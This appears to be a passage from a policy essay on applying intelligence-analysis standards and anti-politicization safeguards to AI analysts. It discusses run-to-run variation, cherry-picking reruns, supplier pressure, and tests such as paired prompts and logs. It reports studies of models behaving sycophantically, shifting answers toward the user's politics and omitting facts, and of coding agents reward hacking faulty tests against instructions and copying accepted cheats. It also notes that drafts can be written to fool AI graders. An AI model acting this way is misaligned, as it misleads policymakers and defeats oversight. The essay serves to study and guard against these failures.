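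A reader can still judge whether the stated argument supports the conclusion, and for many purposes that is enough, since human analysts do not always know their own reasons either. It is not enough if the real cause was something the system would leave out of its explanation, such as the answer the user seemed to want. A system can also list its assumptions without showing which one the argument depends on. In the Marenian case, testers could add the information that the president's office sometimes deals with gangs directly. If the judgment really depended on the assumption that orders pass through the interior ministry, it should become less certain.

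A language model can write ten alternative explanations in seconds, so including them in an assessment no longer shows that anyone took them seriously. Pfaff warns that these models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and recommends using several models together with human judgment. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Models trained on much the same text may agree because they share a mistake, much as the members of Kent's board did over Cuba.

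AI could help more with evaluating alternatives than with inventing them. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes, a reviewer could have asked a system with access to both sides' files to compare the measurements of the tubes with those of the Iraqi rocket. The Cipher Brief argued in July 2026 that AI tools could also record which alternatives an analyst considered and how she weighed her sources, which finished papers usually leave out. Such a record would help a reviewer spot omitted evidence, provided it showed what had happened rather than a tidy account written afterward.

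**Changes of judgment.** AI may help most with this standard. A program can find every earlier paper on a subject, compare the old judgments with the new one, and flag any change that the author has not explained. Busy editors may miss such changes, especially when another agency published the earlier paper.

An AI analyst can change its judgment for reasons that ICD 203 did not anticipate. It may give different answers to the same question on the same evidence. A new version of the model may also rate a coup "unlikely" where the old version wrote "roughly even chance", although nothing has happened in the country. Under the directive, analysts should explain a changed judgment by citing new information or reasoning, and a software update is neither. ICD 505 does require agencies to test for unexpected shifts in performance and to warn of changes that could significantly harm another agency's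 work. It would make sense for agencies to go further by running the old and new versions on the same files and telling readers when only the model has changed. They could also run each version several times and report how much the answers vary.

**Accuracy.** A machine's forecasts are easier to score than an analyst's because it can answer thousands of questions in the time an analyst needs for a few. Testers have to use events that happened after the model's training and keep later reports out of its files, or they will be measuring its ability to recall or look up answers instead of its ability to forecast. Judgments about hidden facts, such as whether a country has a weapon, will remain hard to score whether a human or a machine makes them.

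### Machines that grade the drafts

The CIA's assistants are supposed to check drafts as well as write them. Those checks could fix two weaknesses of the present reviews, which happen after publication and cover only a sample of papers. They may also become the only practical way to review some analysis. The Cipher Brief's June article describes a hypothetical ambassador who questions an AI system in the half hour before a meeting. Such a conversation might never produce a paper for ODNI's graders to read.

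A machine might also grade more consistently than the human raters in the Melbourne experiment did, but its scores could still be consistently wrong. If the official guide rewards headings, as one of those raters complained, an AI system trained on human scores could learn the same preference. An AI analyst that revised its drafts until they passed would then get better at headings, whether or not its analysis improved.

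*AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge whether AI systems comply with regulations, similarly warns that developers could write their documentation to suit the model checking it. If the same model writes and grades an assessment, it is likely to miss its own errors even when nobody tailors the text to it.

Agencies could test the grader with drafts that contain known faults. They could start with the slanted Marenian draft, though a program could catch "serious possibility" by searching for the phrase. A harder draft would use the correct terms throughout but leave out the police raids on the gang. No grader could detect that omission from the text alone, but one that can search the underlying reports might detect it before the paper reached the president.

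Faster production could still overwhelm the people who have the final say. In *Judgment Under Tempo* (2026), Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital platforms that reward speed make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. If an office uses AI to write five times as many papers with the same staff, each paper gets a fifth of the human attention.

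### Purchasing rules and developers' norms

In July 2025 President Trump gave the government a second written rule on objectivity, alongside ICD 203, that could apply to an AI analyst. He ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which overlaps with ICD 203's standards on objectivity and uncertainty. The second requires a model to be neutral and nonpartisan, and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

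The exception for prompted judgments is reasonable when a user wants help with a campaign speech, but ICD 203 has no such exception. An analyst who slants an assessment toward a policy violates the directive even if a policymaker asked her to. A model that slants an assessment at a policymaker's request could therefore satisfy the purchasing rule and still violate the analytic standards.

The order may not apply to AI analysts anyway, because it allows exceptions for national security systems, which include the intelligence agencies' classified networks. Its example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. A buyer who looked mainly for that would be unlikely to notice a model's bias toward the administration's policies.

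The companies that make the models have published their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to take an objective point of view by default, and the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 calls for calibrated confidence and even-handedness on political subjects. These rules are broader than ICD 203 and guide a model's training, whereas the directive gives reviewers standards to check each paper against. Both companies let business customers change some defaults, and Anthropic's document allows for specialized models that do not fully follow it. An agency therefore cannot assume that the system on its classified network behaves like the public version, and would have to test the version it uses with its own instructions in place.

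## Applying distance, dissent and an ombudsman to AI analysts

Reviewers can apply most of the written standards to a paper whether a person or an AI wrote it. The other safeguards protect people. Separation keeps policymakers from influencing analysts' careers, footnotes let an agency disagree with the majority, and an ombudsman hears complaints from analysts whose managers are slanting their work. An AI analyst has no career to threaten or advance, but a policymaker who wants a particular answer has other ways to get it.

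### Where pressure can enter

An AI analyst's answer depends on choices that people make before and after it writes anything.

| Point of pressure | What someone could do | A comparable case with human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Buy the model whose answers suit the policy | Appointing an intelligence chief who already agrees |
| Training | Train the model further on papers that take the favored line | CIA managers rewarding judgments that fitted the consensus on Iraq |
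| Standing instructions | Add a sentence that the model receives before every question | The ceiling on MACV's count of the enemy in Vietnam |
| Sources supplied | Leave inconvenient reports out of the files | The Office of Special Plans sending raw reports around the analysts |
| Wording of the question | Build the answer into the question | Asking where Iraq's weapons are |
| Choice of output | Ask again until the favored answer appears | Quoting the one convenient paper among several |

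This list is an inference from how such systems work. There seems to be no public case of an intelligence agency misusing an AI analyst in any of these ways.

The choice of model can partly determine the answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. It varied the country and the wording and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM in 23 percent.

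Wording had a smaller effect, and only on some models. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased nuclear recommendations by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five. The models were choosing among policy options, which analysts are not supposed to do, so the figures don't measure how much their assessments would differ.

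### Asking until the answer is right

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question about the same files can produce different answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the prompts. The share ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain a little of the variation.

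Suppose an official asks an AI analyst whether the government of Marenia is directing the Dockers, the invented gang. The system answers "unlikely" in 90 percent of runs and "likely", the answer he wants, in 10 percent. If he asks 20 times and the runs are independent, the chance that he gets "likely" at least once is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.

| Share of runs that give the favored answer | Chance of getting it in 5 runs | In 20 runs | In 100 runs |
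|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

The official has not overruled anyone or edited a word. The paper he keeps may use the right probability terms and describe its sources properly. A reviewer who sees only that paper would have no reason to suspect that the other 19 exist.

He need not be dishonest either. If he reruns the question whenever an answer looks wrong to him and stops when one looks right, he will end up with the favored answer just as often. Pillar described managers who ask tougher questions about unwelcome drafts than about welcome ones, and selectively rerunning a question is a much faster version of the same habit.

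A reader who saw all 20 answers would probably find about two in favor and 18 against, and would learn from this that the paper he had been given was unusual. The split would not mean the government has a 10 percent chance of being guilty, because the share of runs measures how consistent the system is, and a system can be consistently wrong.

### What a model does with the reader's wishes

Kent worried that analysts who know what the boss hopes for might lean that way even without a threat to their careers. Language models have no salary or security clearance to lose, but they have a similar fault called sycophancy, a tendency to shift an answer toward what the user seems to believe or want.

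Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured political sycophancy in 13 models. They wrote 450 short, neutral news items about American policy disputes, each with evidence for both sides, and asked the models to comment. In some versions they told the model which of nine political types the user belonged to, such as "Committed Conservatives". In others they added a first-person opinion, and in others they did both. Three AI models, two of which were among the 13, scored the comments from −10 for the far left to +10 for the far right.

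All 13 models moved toward the politics they associated with the label, even though the user had expressed no opinion. The two most sensitive moved up to 9 points right for conservative labels and 7 points left for progressive ones. Most models also moved toward a stated opinion, but those that reacted most to labels tended to react least to opinions. Kimi-K2.5, among the most sensitive to labels, even moved away from the user's stated opinion. An agency that tested it only with stated opinions might conclude that it resisted pressure, and then deploy it in an office where its input shows that the reader works for the White House.

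The judges also recorded how the comments were slanted.

| Share of comments that | Neither label nor opinion | Label only | Opinion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated one position as the only defensible one | 18% | 30% | 38% | 49% |
| Left out one side's facts or arguments | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% |

The second row matters more for intelligence work, because reviewers of finished papers rarely catch omissions.

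The study is a limited guide to AI analysts. The researchers asked for opinions on domestic politics, where there is often no right answer, and they set the models to reason as little as possible. An intelligence question with good evidence might leave less room for slanting. Human scores agreed only moderately with the AI judges' scores in a check of 100 comments.

Fu and colleagues did not test an instruction to act as a neutral analyst, but one of their results is a reason not to rely on such an instruction. They gave five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character. The character changed where a model's answers started, but it explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far the user's details moved them.

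### Whether sycophantic advice leads to worse decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

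The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. A more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker moderating effect, but even it did not push people significantly further apart than no chatbot. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 percent had predicted that AI advice would push people apart. The chatbot's advice probably contained enough useful information to outweigh its flattery.

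This is good news for an undecided policymaker, because the participants also made their own choices and had not promised anyone a particular result. The leaders Rovner describes have already committed themselves in public and need a document to show to Congress or the voters. Such a leader can quote the arguments for his policy and ignore those against it. An assessment with 63 percent more arguments for his policy than against it would suit him well, even if the same text would have moderated an undecided reader.

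The users found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which weakens the fear that suppliers will have to flatter officials to keep their contracts. But officials who buy a system to win an argument may want different things from people who want to make a good decision.

### Separating the reader from the controls

Kent separated policymakers from analysts. With an AI analyst, a single official could fill both roles by writing the standing instructions, choosing the files, asking the question and keeping the answer he likes. Kent's argument implies that this official should control only the subject of the question, and that somebody outside the policy office would have to maintain the instructions and the files. This is an inference from his rule, and none of the studies above tested such an arrangement.

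The same office could keep the reader's identity from the model. Fu and colleagues mention a related proposal called self-blinding, in which a model forms its answer without the details that might bias it. Removing the name may not be enough, because the question can reveal just as much. Stephen Miller's question about Tren de Aragua closely followed the wording of the Alien Enemies Act, so a system could have inferred which answer would be useful without knowing who asked. A human analyst would need to rewrite such questions in neutral terms, much as a national intelligence officer writes the terms of reference for an estimate.

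Gates would probably have objected that this restores the distance he wanted to remove. An ambassador who has half an hour before a meeting cannot wait for someone to rewrite her questions. An agency could let officials question the system freely and reserve the stricter procedure for papers it issues as its own assessments. Someone would then have to enforce a rule against officials presenting the informal answers as the agency's view.

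The office that held the controls would still work for an agency head whom the president can fire at will. Separation would stop an assistant secretary, but not the DNI, from changing the instructions.

### Government leverage over suppliers

The government can also pressure the company that makes the model. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for guiding fully autonomous weapons. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out of military platforms. The Pentagon also labeled the company a supply chain risk.

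The courts have disagreed about the label. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. Her ruling lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but not order the rest of the government to cut ties (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin had seen no basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals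 court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

The dispute was about how the military could use the models, and nobody has alleged that the government wanted different intelligence judgments. A customer may also have good reasons to drop a supplier that will not do what the customer wants. But the case shows how much power a president has over the companies. A similar order could replace the AI analyst in every agency at once, without anyone reviewing its analysis. Other suppliers will have noticed, and one that feared losing government business might adjust a model before anyone asked.

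Suppliers also have power, because a company could change its model's behavior in an update, and an agency that relied on that company alone might not notice. In April, Michael Ellis said that the CIA wanted several suppliers so that the "whims of a single company" could not limit what it did with AI, according to GovExec. Having several suppliers would protect the agency from any one company, but it would also make each company easier to replace, and so easier for the government to pressure.

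The 2025 order on "unbiased" AI gives officials another means of pressure. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal research institute, objects that agencies must withhold contracts from companies whose models do not meet the agency's own definition of "truth-seeking". The order may matter less to intelligence agencies because it has exceptions for national security systems.

Congress dealt with part of the problem in December 2025, when it provided that its new rules on AI models do not authorize intelligence officials to direct a supplier "to alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). But the provision does not forbid officials to make the request under some other authority, or to hint at it during contract negotiations.

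### Dissent among copies

When the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, dissented on Iraq's nuclear program, it had its own experts and its own reading of the evidence, and it belonged to a department with different interests. If the agencies all drafted with the same AI model, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right.

Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error in one paper out of five. Three such reviewers whose mistakes are independent would all miss it in 0.8 percent of papers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Three copies of a model that share a blind spot could all miss it in 20 percent.

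Buying models from several suppliers may help, depending on the subject. When Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different answers in the crisis scenarios. On whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, no pair did, because every model almost always advised against it. That may be sound advice, but governments do not always follow it. South Africa, for example, once built nuclear weapons. If the models assumed that other governments reason as they do, all eight could make the same bad forecast.

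AI agents that read one another's work can also pick up bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish.

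Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94 percent of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had labeled "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who saw them, 59 (34 percent) still cheated.

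Objections worked much better when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if nobody had yet labeled the cheat, but 82 percent cheated if the system had already accepted it. An honest agent's note in the shared record, above its own code, made almost no difference.

Vaid tested only programming, where the rule was explicit and the fault easy to demonstrate. Nobody has shown that AI analysts would copy a slanted assessment in the same way. If they did, a slanted paper that had passed review would become a model for new drafts, as the accepted cheat did. A dissenting footnote would still inform human readers, but it might do little to stop other AI analysts from repeating the judgment. It would be sensible to have each system record its own view before seeing any other, and to circulate objections before anyone approves a paper,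 though this is an inference from the programming results.

Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A good result on one task therefore does not guarantee that a model will dissent on another.

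An agency could instead instruct a model to attack every draft. But whoever wrote the instruction would be choosing the challenger, which was Team B's weakness.

### Who could complain

Claude Opus 5.5 could report the faulty test because the instructions gave it the option. An agency could give an AI analyst a similar option, such as a form that goes straight to the ombudsman. But many of the other agents had the same option and cheated anyway, and anyone who controls the instructions can remove it. A model also cannot resign, as Barry Zulauf was ready to do, or testify to Congress about who put pressure on it.

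People would have to complain on an AI analyst's behalf. A human analyst who edits its drafts might notice that they had changed although the evidence had not. A manager might ask an engineer to add a sentence to its instructions. Someone at another agency might give a similar system the same files and get a different answer. ICD 203's complaint procedure is for analysts, so ODNI would need to make clear that engineers and contractors can use it too.

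The nearest existing channel may be one for users of government AI in general. A December 2025 White House memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, implemented the "unbiased" AI order. According to an online guide, *Federal ‘Unbiased AI’ Rules*, agencies had until March 2026 to give users a clear way to report violations. But a paper slanted at a manager's request might not count as a violation, because of the exception for prompted judgments.

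An ombudsman investigating a complaint would need to know which version of the model wrote the paper, what its instructions were and who had changed them. The ombudsman would also need the files, the exact wording of each question, every answer, and the name of the person who chose among the answers. Zulauf never found out who had written the March 2020 talking points, but with a log that recorded names, an ombudsman could answer that kind of question in minutes.

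The same log could harm the analysts it is meant to help, because a director who could search it would see which of them had asked the system for evidence against his policy. Access would have to be limited to the ombudsman and perhaps an inspector general. Since nobody could read every answer, the system could alert the ombudsman whenever someone had asked the same question many times before issuing a paper. No agency appears to have proposed such a procedure for an ombudsman.

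### Possible equivalents

| Arrangement | What it could do | Main weakness | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and logged instructions | Show who changed what the system was told | A director can approve a slanted instruction openly | Pfaff recommends logs; putting the instructions out of the reader's reach is an inference from Kent |
| Keeping all runs | Reveal that someone asked until he got the favored answer | An official can ask on a different system | Inference from the variation that Jensen and colleagues found |
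| Paired tests | Measure how much the reader's preference changes the answer | Miss any slant that both versions share | Fu and colleagues use a similar design; applying it to assessments is an inference |
| Outside audit | Check the system as the agency has set it up | Auditors need secret files and protection from dismissal | Jensen and colleagues call for independent evaluation; having the auditors report to Congress is an inference |
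| Human analysts who sign | Provide someone who can refuse, complain and testify | The pressure returns to a person with a career | McMahon wants human analysts to own the analysis; the signature is an inference |

Paired tests are the most promising safeguard because testers can find out what an AI analyst would have written for a leader with the opposite wishes, which nobody can do with human analysts.

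In the Marenian case, they could ask the question 200 times with a note that the reader hopes the government is guilty, and 200 times with a note that he hopes it is innocent. Suppose the system answers "likely" in 20 percent of the first set and 10 percent of the second. The gap of 10 percentage points is almost three times its standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 runs in each set, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

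The testers should also vary the reader's job without mentioning his hopes, since some models respond more to labels than to opinions. Neither test would detect a slant from the model's training or standing instructions, because it would affect both sets of answers equally. To look for such a slant, testers could give the same files to other models, or to the same model with different instructions, and have human experts judge which answer the evidence supports.

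The chance to run such tests is the best argument for AI analysts. If an agency kept the old version of a model and the files, an ombudsman could repeat the analysis years later and see whether an instruction had changed the result. Dismissals like Gabbard's firing of Michael Collins could not intimidate a model, and engineers who found a fault could correct it in every copy.

But a director could slant every copy just as quickly. One engineer could add a sentence to the AI analyst's instructions, and perhaps nobody else would know. To slant human analysts' work, the director would have to pressure many people, and some would object, keep the emails or talk to investigators. Outsiders learned of Joe Kent's emails and the ceiling in Saigon because other people had been involved.

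The tests therefore protect analysis only if the director cannot control who runs them or hide the results. The December 2025 law requires agencies to track how well their AI performs and tells the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the DNI, to set standards for testing. Its examples are translation and object recognition, not written assessments. All these officials work under the DNI or an agency head. An auditor who reported to the intelligence committees would be more independent, but the administration would still control the classified systems and files the auditor needed.

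A human signature would be a weak safeguard unless the analyst had time to read the sources and the right to refuse to sign. Policymakers could pressure her as they have other analysts, so she would also need the older safeguards. If an agency replaced most of its analysts with AI, few of the people left would know enough to refuse, and a director who wanted to override their objections would have fewer people to remove.
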